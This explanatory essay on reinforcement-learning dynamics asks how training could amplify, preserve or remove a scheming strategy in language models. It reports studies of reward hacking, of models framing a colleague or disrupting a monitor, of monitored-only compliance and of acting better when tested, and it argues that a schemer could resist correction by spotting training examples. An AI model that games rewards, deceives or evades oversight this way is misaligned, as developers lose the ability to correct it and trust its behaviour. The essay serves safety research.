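### Why the more common strategy pulls ahead

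In the simplest model of this process, each strategy i has an adjustable number z_i, its logit, and the model picks the strategy with probability

w_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

This is the softmax function, which language models also use to choose the next word. Following the exact gradient of expected reward changes the logits at the rate

dz_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

where R̄ is the model's average reward. The bracket is the strategy's advantage. The factor w_i is there because training only reinforces what the model samples, so a strategy that the model uses twice as often gets twice as much reinforcement.

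Suppose a model uses strategy A in 20% of its answers and strategy B in 10%. Both always succeed, and the other 70% of answers fail. The average reward is 0.3, so A and B have the same advantage, 0.7. But A's logit rises at a rate of 0.14 and B's at only 0.07, so the gap between them grows.

GRPO has the same tendency. In a group of G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of answer g is

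Â_g = (r_g − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σ_g Â_g ∇ log π(y_g | x)

Suppose a group of eight answers contains three that use A, one that uses B and four failures. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of about 1 and each failure about −1. The update therefore reinforces A three times and B once. Full versions of GRPO also limit how far one batch can change an answer's probability, but *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit makes little difference when the steps are small.

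Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, calculated the average effect of a GRPO step on two equally rewarded strategies, A and B. The step changes the logarithm of w_A/w_B by an amount proportional to w_A − w_B, so the leading strategy's advantage grows faster as it gets larger.

### How far the lead grows

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed the softmax model for a mixture of fixed policies, each of which can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Training changes only how often the model uses each policy. Provided that the policies don't all earn the same reward in training, their Proposition 2.1 has two parts:

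1. The share of every policy that earns less than the best reward shrinks to zero.
2. If two policies both earn the best reward, the one that starts with the larger share keeps gaining on the other.

The proof of the second part uses the quantity v_i = exp(−z_i), which is smaller for more common policies. If A and B earn the same reward, v_B − v_A stays constant during training. The ratio of their shares is

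w_A/w_B = v_B/v_A = 1 + (v_B − v_A)/v_A

As long as the model sometimes does worse than the best policy, training raises A's logit, so v_A falls and the ratio rises.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the leader's share eventually goes to 100%. In this model it does, because the changes to the logits always sum to zero. The logits of the failing policies fall without limit, so the leader's logit must rise without limit, and v_A goes to zero. The table shows this for the example with starting shares of 20%, 10% and 70%.

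| Success rate | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | 14 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 43 to 1 |

Much of the concentration happens when the model has almost no reward left to gain. Even then, reward shifts the model between equally good strategies only through prompts on which it still sometimes fails, because a group without failures produces no update in GRPO.

### Alice and Bob

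Barzdukas and colleagues also tested their idea on a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. They put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" in front of multiple-choice questions and wrote example answers for two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the policy's name. After fine-tuning on 1,500 examples, split equally between the two policies, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

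Next, the researchers ran GRPO on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. In five runs with different random seeds, the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its average accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On the same questions under label B, it fell from 0.40 to 0. Training under label B had the opposite effect. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

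The same thing happened in a version where the policies had no names, and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The researchers trained the model under the label where only the Chinese-reasoning policy answered, using a reward that didn't depend on the language. The share of answers with Chinese reasoning rose from about 40% to at least 95% under both labels, and accuracy under the other label fell from 55% to 11%.

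These experiments show that reinforcement learning can change how often a model uses a whole strategy, and that the model's behavior on other prompts changes accordingly. But they test only the first part of the proposition, because Alice earns reward on the training questions and Bob earns none. Testing the second part requires two policies that earn equal reward in training but behave differently elsewhere.

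Another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues comes close to testing this view. They fine-tuned a model on examples of three policies, which answered questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled 2025, for which the 2025 and 2026 policies earn the same reward. If training had preserved their 3 to 1 ratio, the 2025 policy could have reached at most 75% of answers, but it reached 81%. This fits the idea that the more common of two equally rewarded strategies becomes more common still. However, the margin is small, and the model may not have started at exactly 3 to 1.

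### Chance in small groups

The softmax analysis uses the exact gradient, as if each group contained infinitely many answers, but real groups are small. If A and B each make up a quarter of a model's answers, about 80% of groups of eight contain more of one than the other. Each such group pushes the model towards whichever strategy happened to come up more often.

Rad and colleagues liken this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is from one generation to the next in a finite population. In their approximation, the typical random change per step is proportional to the learning rate and to 1/√G, where G is the group size, so increasing G from 8 to 32 halves it.

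In the standard neutral model of population genetics, no variant has an advantage, and chance alone eventually brings one of them to fixation, meaning that it takes over completely. A variant's chance of fixation equals its starting share. Its share stays the same on average, and it always ends at either 0 or 1, so the average final share is the fraction of runs in which the variant takes over. If the same rule held in reinforcement learning, a scheming strategy behind 1% of a model's successful answers would take over in about 1 run in 100.

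It could take a very long time for one strategy to take over through drift, and training may well stop first. Under Rad and colleagues' approximation, halving the learning rate or quadrupling the group size quadruples the expected time.

In one experiment, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python code but rewarded each program with a probability of 50%, whether or not it was correct. Average accuracy over five runs was 12.8% at the start and 13.4% after 1,410 steps. The average should hardly move under neutral drift or without any drift, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two. Drift on different problems could also cancel out within a run. Detecting drift would require measuring how the runs differ in their choice of strategy.

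Researchers also need to distinguish drift from a trait that spreads because it tends to occur in successful answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use an equation that George Price developed for evolutionary biology. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average level T of the trait then changes by

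ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive if training makes answers with the trait more likely than answers without it. It should fluctuate around zero for a trait unrelated to reward, apart from the advantage that common strategies have, and should be positive on average for a trait that often accompanies success.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small Qwen model that solved arithmetic problems with a user's suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right and measured how far a wrong one swayed the model. The equation closely tracked changes in this effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces another framework for measuring such pressures and notes that discussion of them currently relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

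### Why two analyses of GRPO disagree

Rad and colleagues conclude that the correct strategy with the largest starting share wins even without sampling noise. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that without noise GRPO leaves the ratios between correct strategies unchanged, and that noise causes one or a few to take over by chance. Under the first account, a scheming strategy that starts at 1% almost always loses to an equally rewarded honest strategy that starts at 99%. Under the second, it has about a 1 in 100 chance of winning.

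The two analyses make different assumptions about how a training step changes probabilities. Rad and colleagues assume ordinary gradient steps on the logits, as in the softmax model. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar assume that training follows the steepest path in the space of probabilities, using a measure of distance that makes it costly to change rare strategies by large amounts. This gives

dw_i/dt = w_i · (r_i − R̄)

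which is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. The right-hand side is the same as in the softmax model, but here it gives the change in the share itself instead of the logit. In the earlier example, A's share of 20% grows at a rate of 0.14 and B's share of 10% at 0.07. Both therefore grow by the same percentage, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1 throughout training.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that the softmax model becomes the replicator equation if training uses the natural gradient, which corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities. Rad and colleagues also get the replicator equation by adding a penalty at each step for moving away from the current policy.

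Neither assumption describes a language model exactly, because its strategies share billions of parameters instead of each having a separate logit, and developers usually train it with a variant of Adam. Ordinary gradient steps seem closer to practice when the choice of strategy depends on a single word, such as "Alice" or "Bob", because the model picks that word with a softmax. Lochab and colleagues observed the predicted concentration in a small softmax policy with three correct answers. When the answers started out equally likely, the policy concentrated on an arbitrary one. But the experiment assumed a softmax policy, so it can't show which account fits a large model better.

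If both effects are present and the steps are small, a rare strategy's chance of taking over should be lower than its starting share, because the average step moves the model towards the more common strategy. Noise matters most when two strategies start with nearly equal shares.

The training method also matters. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, tends to even out the probabilities of the preferred answers. A bonus for randomness, which some developers add to keep a model's answers varied, has a similar effect. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, this bonus alone makes the logarithm of w_A/w_B shrink steadily towards zero. Lochab and colleagues propose a penalty that spreads probability evenly over the correct answers, and it increased the variety of solutions to mathematics problems.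 If a rare scheming strategy earned full reward, methods like these could make it more common.

### Motives that look the same in training

The research group Geodesic applied the softmax model to an AI's motives. In its toy model, an AI has three patterns of thinking. The ineffective pattern usually fails the task. The aligned and misaligned patterns usually succeed, with equal success rates in training. Outside training, the aligned pattern still succeeds but the misaligned one doesn't.

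Geodesic started three runs with the same low success rate but different shares of the aligned and misaligned patterns. Success rates in training followed the same curve in all three, so the runs couldn't be told apart by their reward. But whichever pattern was more common at the start came to dominate, and only the run that started with more aligned than misaligned thinking did well outside training. When Geodesic simulated small batches for two equally rewarded actions, runs from an even start ended in different places, and they spread out more with higher learning rates and smaller batches. Geodesic describes the models as aids to intuition and says they don't prove that language models behave this way.

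Chance matters less if a motive leaves no trace in the sampled text. In the model of motives, the pattern that produced a successful training answer, aligned or misaligned, can't be identified from the answer. A gradient computed from the answer therefore reinforces each pattern in proportion to its current share. A batch can't contain more of the rarer motive by chance, and two motives that start with equal shares keep them however noisy the batches are. A rare motive can take over by chance only if it shows up in the sampled text, for instance in the reasoning before the answer.

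The experiment in which Kimi K2.6 learned to comply mainly when monitored may be an example of training amplifying one of several equally rewarded strategies, since always complying would have earned the same reward. If the implanted traits meant that most early compliance came with reasoning about oversight, training would have reinforced that reasoning along with the compliance. This would explain why the gap between monitored and unmonitored compliance widened so much in the model with those traits, but confirming it would require counting how many of the early compliant answers included such reasoning.

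### Strategies that the model never samples

A strategy with a share of exactly zero stays at zero in both the softmax model and the replicator equation. Rad and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind can reweight the reasoning a model already has but can't reliably extend it. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) likewise describe reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviors from pretraining.

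A softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the question is whether the strategy ever turns up. Kim and Barke (2026), in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, note that if an answer has probability q, the chance that N samples all miss it is

(1 − q)^N

The Alice and Bob training runs each sampled about 128,000 answers. If q is one in a million, the chance that a run never samples such an answer is 88%. If q is one in ten thousand, the answer would probably appear about a dozen times, but most groups would still not contain it. Lochab and colleagues point out that a correct answer loses probability when updates reinforce only other answers.

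This is a serious obstacle for a strategy that needs several unusual steps of reasoning. If four such steps each occur independently in 1% of answers, all four occur in one answer in 100 million. Reinforcement learning could make the complete strategy more common once the model had sampled it, but if the separate steps add no reward, nothing makes the combination more likely before then. If the complete strategy earned more reward than the alternatives, a low starting share would matter less, as in the toy model of *Physics of RL*.

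Developers sometimes make rare successes more common by giving the model hints while it generates answers. Kim and Barke show that this can favor one of two equally rewarded answers. In their example, two correct answers have probabilities of 1% and 4% without hints, and 10% and 2% with them. If developers train on the hinted answers without correcting for the changed probabilities, the first answer gets an effective reward of 10 and the second 0.5. A hint that happened to bring out strategic reasoning could therefore make that reasoning more common, even though the official reward didn't favor it.

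Shared parameters also loosen the limit somewhat, because training on some answers can make others more likely without sampling them. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the model's behavior on questions with label B changed completely, even though reinforcement learning never used those questions. But reward doesn't guide such side effects, so a scheming strategy would have to first arise from them by accident, or come from an earlier stage such as pretraining.

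## The view that changing the objective removes the barrier

A barrier exists only under a particular loss, so a network can cross it while developers train on a different loss, and remain on the other side when they return to the original one.

The two-well loss (x² − 1)² shows how large a change this takes. Add a tilt of strength c towards the right:

L_c(x) = (x² − 1)² − c·x

The slope is now 4x(x² − 1) − c. To the left of the hill, the first term never exceeds about 1.54. With c = 1, the slope still reaches zero at x ≈ −0.84, so a network that starts in the left well stops there and slides back to −1 when the tilt ends. With c = 2, the left well disappears, so the network descends to x ≈ 1.19 and settles at 1 once the developers restore the original loss.

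The second stage also has to last long enough for the network to pass the top of the original hill, which takes 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.05 and c = 2. If the tilt ends after 24 steps, the network is at −0.06 and rolls back to −1. The original loss rises from 0 to almost 1 during those 24 steps, but training doesn't correct this because it is using a different loss.

Removing the hill isn't enough, because the network would stay where it was if the second loss were flat between −1 and 1.

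### Changes of objective in real training

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an idea of how often the objective changes. Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Two stages of midtraining came next, followed by supervised fine-tuning and four weeks of large-scale reinforcement learning. Reflection also merged separately trained experts into one model and ran reinforcement learning for safety.

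Any of these changes could help a network past a barrier. Predicting what a liar or a spy will do next lowers a network's pretraining loss, so pretraining may build parts of strategic reasoning that reward could not have built piece by piece. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers, regardless of the reward they would earn later. In reinforcement learning, one set of tasks may penalize a habit that the next set rewards.

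The training data also shift as the policy changes, but this does not necessarily change the reward landscape. Expected reward averages over the policy's own answers, so with fixed prompts and a fixed reward it remains the same function of the parameters. The function changes if, for instance, developers drop problems that the model now always solves or train a new reward model on its latest answers.

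*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple case in which one training stage enabled the next. A model had to write search queries, but every query was malformed, so all its answers failed the same format check and the reward stayed flat. After brief supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples, some attempts passed and others failed, which gave reinforcement learning a gradient. The obstacle was a plateau, and a supervised stage could similarly help a model cross a plateau on the way to scheming.

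### Varying goals in evolution and in small networks

The idea has some support from biology. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) studied simulated populations whose goal changed over time. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarizes and explains those results. In one example, a logic circuit had to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR means exactly one of two inputs is on. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between this formula and one with OR in place of AND.

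Populations whose goal varied between related goals like these reached a perfect solution in fewer generations than populations with a constant goal. The speed-up was larger for harder goals. For logic circuits, it grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a constant goal, so a goal that took 100 times as long had a speed-up about 25 times as large.

The 2009 model reduces the explanation to two numbers, a and b, with a small penalty ε(a² + b²). The first goal requires a + b = 1 and the second a − b = 1. Under the first goal alone, hill-climbing quickly reaches the line a + b = 1, then moves slowly along it towards (½, ½), where the penalty is smallest. With ε = 0.001, movement along the line is about 2,000 times slower than the approach to it. When the goals alternate, each has a steep slope in the direction where the other is nearly flat, so the system soon reaches (1, 0),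 which satisfies both.

Goals chosen at random usually had no good solution in common, and switching between them left the system good at neither. The model also has plateaus but no barriers. In lecture slides, Nemenman extends the idea to barriers, noting that waiting for a fitness valley to disappear is often quicker than crossing it.

Ruiz-García, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Tilting the playing field*, tested something similar in neural networks. They multiplied the loss on each class of examples by a factor that rose and fell, so that training emphasized one class after another. A network that fits every example perfectly has zero loss whatever the factors are, so the cycle changes the path training takes but leaves the perfect solutions the same. On points arranged in three spiral arms, a network with 100 hidden units reached about 65% training accuracy under the fixed loss and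 nearly 100% with a suitable cycle.

Ruiz-García and colleagues argue that a changing loss lets a network cross barriers in the fixed loss while it descends in the current one. Their measurements suggest that large steps also helped. The fixed loss had valleys too narrow for the learning rate, and in the runs that cycled the loss, the network repeatedly bounced out of narrowing valleys until it found a wide one. Cycling the loss raised accuracy on new photographs from 73% to 79% for one image network, but gave no significant gain for another.

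Repeatedly changing the objective can also make switching easier. *Dynamical Batching* (2026) cycled through classes by changing the mix of examples in each batch. Early in training, each switch altered many weights. Late in training, most of the change occurred in a small set of weights, which was largely the same set at each switch.

In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained the same language model on the same data with six different losses. The GRPO-trained model stayed in the same basin, while direct preference optimization (DPO) produced a model behind a loss barrier. DPO follows its own loss, so training need not have increased that loss to get there.

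### Side effects of narrow training

If a training stage directly rewards strategic behavior and the model becomes strategic, the removal of a barrier explains little, because the developers trained the behavior. A change of objective is more relevant to accidental scheming if it rewards something else and produces the strategic disposition as a side effect.

A second parameter, z, shows how this can happen. Start at x = −1 and z = 0, and train on

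L₂(x, z) = (x + z − 3)²

The gradient is the same for x and z, so both rise by 2 and the network ends at (1, 2). A network with x = −1 and z = 4 would have had the same loss, so the loss does not favor x = 1. The value of x changed because training split the required increase between x and z, and it stays at 1 when training returns to (x² − 1)².

Emergent misalignment, broad misbehavior that follows training on a narrow task, looks like such a side effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models then behaved in toxic and harmful ways on general prompts, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not have this effect.

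The educational control suggests that the flaws themselves don't cause the change. One plausible explanation is that a model learns from pretraining text what malicious characters are like, and fine-tuning on unexplained sabotage makes it more likely to act like one in any context. The resulting model is openly hostile, though, so this isn't an example of scheming.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) used a setup closer to ordinary training. Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task. The researchers told a model about some hacks, through synthetic documents or a prompt, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those hacks worked. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

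Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In the document version, the stages were:

1. Train on about 70,000 synthetic documents that describe three hacks, such as making a program exit with a success signal before the tests can fail.
2. Fine-tune on ordinary instructions.
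3. Run reinforcement learning on programming problems, with no mention of the hacks in the prompt.
4. Measure misalignment in six tests unrelated to the hacks.

Both sizes of the Olmo 3 model learned to hack. The table gives misalignment rates after reinforcement learning for two runs of each.

| Run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
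| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Training rewarded hacking but not framing a colleague. To isolate the effect of the hacking, Golechha and colleagues also ran a control with the same training but the hacks disabled. The 32B model was significantly more misaligned than its control. The evidence for the 7B model was weaker, because its control had also become slightly more misaligned. The documents had already raised the 32B model's average misalignment before reinforcement learning, an increase Anthropic had not seen in its own model.

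The documents seem to have helped mainly by giving reinforcement learning some hacking to amplify. When the prompt didn't describe the hacks, the original models never hacked, but models trained on the documents very occasionally did. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, never learned to hack from the documents in two runs each.

Anthropic found that inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable, reduced the wider misalignment. The idea, as with the educational framing in Betley's control, is that hacking then no longer suggests a character who breaks rules. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. Across six prompt variants, the rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor were highest with inoculation prompts.

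In a result closer to scheming, telling a hacking 32B model that it was being evaluated lowered its misalignment more than telling it to behave well did. The model behaved well in every answer where it reasoned explicitly about being tested. The differences were small and came from only two models. None of these experiments measured a barrier between the networks before and after training, so they show that narrow training can have broad side effects, but not that it carried a model across a barrier.

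### The state of a model before reinforcement learning

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what earlier training stages contribute. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the text about AI in the training data. They then gave each model a choice between two actions in scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks.

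The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding stories and articles about misaligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the data, raised this to 51%. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs instead lowered it to 9%. On questions that had no matching documents, the texts about misaligned AIs made no difference, while those about well-behaved AIs still lowered the rate from 40% to 6%. Text about strategic characters can therefore shift what a model predicts an AI will do, but the harmful effect was small.

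Earlier training can also determine how a model generalizes from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about the values an assistant should have, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples. The models learned different values.

The difference may not be visible before the next stage begins. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly pretrained model with a billion parameters on 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. They trained one copy on general web text and another on harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of them. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the two refused harmful requests about equally often and scored within about a point of each other on other measures.

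Lu and colleagues then used GRPO to teach both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both models learned the task equally well, but refusals fell by 17 percentage points in the first and 6 in the second. Under DPO, refusals fell by 32 and 24 points. The reward in the arithmetic task did not depend on refusal, so models that looked alike on a flat part of the landscape still responded differently to a new objective.

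A model trained on both safety text and filtered web text lost an average of about 21 points under DPO if the safety text came last, and 36 if it came first. The protection shrank from 9 points to about half a point as the safety text fell from 1% to roughly 0.01% of earlier training. The protected model also refused more harmless requests.

A model's score at the end of one training stage is likewise a poor guide to how well it will perform after the next. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that models with higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning can end up weaker than less accurate ones after identical reinforcement learning. *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT* attributes this to fine-tuning that moves a model too far from its original distribution of answers.

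If one strategy earns more reward than another, a favorable starting state may only delay the switch to the higher-reward one. Geodesic modelled an AI that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly or hack all of them. When hacking was rare at the start, the AI first learned the honest strategy and later switched to hacking.

The softmax model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If a model hacks with probability w and otherwise works honestly, the log-odds of hacking rise at the rate 0.4·w(1 − w), where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If hacking starts at 1% of answers, it takes about 270 units of time to reach half of them. If it starts at 0.1%, it takes about 2,500. Making hacking ten times rarer at the start therefore makes it take nearly ten times as long to reach half, but doesn't remove the pressure towards it.

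### When a later stage undoes the change

A later training stage can also change the objective in a way that removes a disposition an earlier stage created. After the tilt has moved the network to x = 1, a tilt of more than 1.54 in the opposite direction moves it back. A change may also fade without deliberate correction. In the 2009 evolution model, the solution (1, 0) slowly decays towards (½, ½) once the goals stop alternating, because the cost keeps pushing it along the plateau. Weight decay could have a similar effect on a disposition that later training doesn't reward.

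Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed that a small amount of fine-tuning data can reverse which motive a model follows. They midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit over the charter cut this to 13%.

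In conversation, the reversed model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A model's statements about its motives may therefore be a poor test of whether a later training stage has changed them.

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on tasks where both motives earned the same reward. In another model, after supervised fine-tuning, the version with charter midtraining followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points and both versions usually chose profit, so equal reward did not preserve the earlier motive.

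Tice and colleagues got more mixed results. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary model (9% against 34% when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless). But the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs now also behaved better than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target. Other ways of adding these documents did produce a lasting increase in misaligned behavior. According to O'Brien, one of the researchers, alignment pretraining did not protect against emergent misalignment from later fine-tuning on risky advice.

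A scheming disposition lasts only if it does at least as well as the nearby alternatives under each later objective, or if later training ends before removing it. A partly formed schemer that still loses reward on ordinary tasks is like the network at −0.06. When ordinary training resumes, the gradient moves it back.

A working schemer would be harder to remove than the charter motive. The 164 examples worked because following the charter gave the wrong answer on each of them. A schemer that recognized the same examples as training would give the answer its developers wanted, so its reward would not fall. Further training could still make honest reasoning more common or weaken the scheming as a side effect, but examples that only reward good behavior would do little to weaken it directly.

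## Which properties of a network are free to drift

Training constrains some properties of a network strongly and others weakly or not at all. It strongly constrains grammar, which affects the loss on almost every example, but not the answer to a question that never comes up. On the drift view, strategic dispositions are only weakly constrained, so a weak influence could create or remove them with little loss of reward. If training instead constrains them strongly, honest models should tend to stay honest and schemers to keep scheming.

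### How far a network can move

The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures how firmly training holds each direction in parameter space. Its eigenvectors are directions whose effects on the loss simply add up for small moves, and each eigenvalue λ is the curvature along one of them. If a network at a minimum moves a distance dᵢ along each direction i, the loss changes by about

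ΔL ≈ ½ Σᵢ λᵢdᵢ²

Bialek (2026), in *Optimization principles, revisited*, compares the eigenvalues to the stiffness of springs that hold the parameters near their best values.

At the point (−1, 0) on the circle of minima, the eigenvalues are 8 for moves inward or outward and 0 for moves along the circle. The formula gives a loss increase of 0.04 for moving 0.1 outward, close to the true value of 0.044. It gives zero for moving 0.1 sideways, but the true increase is 0.0001 because a straight line gradually leaves the circle. Where the curvature is this low, higher-order terms determine how far a network can move.

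Now suppose the two eigenvalues are 100 and 0.0001. For a given rise in loss, the network can move a distance

d = √(2ΔL/λ)

If the loss may rise by 0.01, the weights can move about 0.014 in the first direction and 14 in the second, a thousand times as far.

Gradient noise has no component in directions that the training data leave completely unconstrained, so something else, such as weight decay or a new objective, has to push a network along them. A steady push of strength f moves the point of balance by f/λ. If f is 0.001, the stiff parameter shifts by 0.00001 and the loose one by 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, the loose parameter needs about 700,000 steps to cover half that distance. After 10,000 steps it has moved about 0.1, which is 10,000 times the stiff parameter's full shift.

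### Stiff and sloppy directions

The terms "stiff" and "sloppy" come from work on models in biology and physics. *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) describes a model of how cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to 68 data points. The eigenvalues of its Hessian differ by a factor of more than a million, so the model is over a thousand times as sensitive to some combinations of parameters as to others. The paper reports the same pattern in models of circadian rhythms and in a quantum physics calculation. But fitting a plane to data gave eigenvalues of roughly equal size, so not every model is sloppy.

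The stiff and sloppy directions are usually combinations of many parameters. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (Bauer, Bialek and colleagues, 2025) examines a small circuit of nerve cells that produces a feeding rhythm in crabs. The circuit's 20 parameters set the number of each type of ion channel in each cell. The eigenvalues span a factor of about 10¹⁰, so some combinations can vary 100,000 times as much as others with the same effect on the rhythm.

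Bauer and colleagues also studied an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, trained until it sorted every training photograph correctly into ten classes. They used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly small parameter changes alter a network's output probabilities. This matrix equals the Hessian when a network fits its data perfectly. The classifier's matrix had only about as many large eigenvalues as there were classes. The rest formed a long tail, with roughly the same number in each tenfold range and no obvious lower limit.

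Having many parameters doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because the tail developed during training and depended on the task. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the network still learned to fit them all, but during training the number of moderate and large eigenvalues grew and the number of the smallest fell. The network therefore had more freedom on a task with regularities than on an arbitrary one.

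Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, trace the pattern to the data in a case they can solve exactly, linear regression. There the Hessian depends only on the correlations among the inputs. In images, text and sound, a few combinations of inputs vary a lot and most vary very little, so Mao and colleagues assume that the eigenvalues fall geometrically:

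λᵢ = exp(−(i − 1)c)

After T steps with learning rate η, gradient descent has multiplied the error along direction i by (1 − ηλᵢ)^T. With c = 0.5, η = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, it removes about 97% of the error along the 11th direction but only about 2% along the 21st. Along the sloppiest directions, the network stays close to its initial values.

Mao and colleagues show that three quantities determine whether training runs stay close to a few dimensions: how quickly the eigenvalues fall, how large the correct weights are compared with the initial ones, and how many steps training takes. If something similar holds for language models, a disposition in a sloppy direction would be easy to shift, but would tend to persist from an earlier stage of training if nothing later pushed on it.

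### The same direction under different losses

A direction is stiff or sloppy only with respect to a particular loss. Take the au + bv network again, with u as a request for honest work and v as signs of monitoring. Suppose that u is always 1, the correct output is always 1, and v is 1 except in a fraction p of the examples, where it is 0. Moving a up and b down by the same amount makes the network rely less on the signs of monitoring. For the squared loss ½(error)², the curvature in that direction is

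p/2

If one request in 10,000 comes without signs of monitoring, the curvature is 0.00005, compared with about 2 for raising a and b together. If half the requests come without such signs, the curvature in the same direction of the same network is 0.25, or 5,000 times as high.

Whether a mixture of strategies can drift also depends on the loss. Expected reward is flat across mixtures of two equally rewarded strategies, so its curvature is zero. But if developers train the model to imitate examples that use each strategy half the time, the loss has a curvature of 4 at the even mixture, measured in the share of either strategy. Supervised fine-tuning would hold the mixture in place, and later reinforcement learning could let it drift.

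Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain why some knowledge ends up in looser directions than other knowledge. The Fisher matrix is an average over examples:

F = (1/N) Σₓ Fₓ

A direction that matters for all N examples keeps its full weight in this average, while one that matters for a single example keeps only 1/N of it. Knowledge that applies to many examples should therefore lie in stiff directions, and memorized details in sloppy ones.

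To test this, Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorize. They then kept only the stiffest directions of the first layer's weights. With about 45 directions, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. The same method could not separate the two kinds of knowledge in the last layer.

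In a second experiment, Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. Near the end of the network, the stiff directions separated real knowledge from memorized errors much better when they computed the Fisher matrix on correctly labeled examples only. They also cite work by Merullo and colleagues, which found reasoning-like structure in the stiff directions of language models and memorized text in the looser ones.

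The parameters behind a strategic disposition could be stiff or loose. If a model reasons about its training before most of its answers, the parameters behind that reasoning affect the loss on most examples and should be fairly stiff. If the disposition is a rule such as "defect when the developers have lost control", which never applies in training, the parameters specific to it could be very loose. Training may well hold a schemer's general planning abilities firmly in place while barely constraining its goal.

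### Refusal under a loss that ignores it

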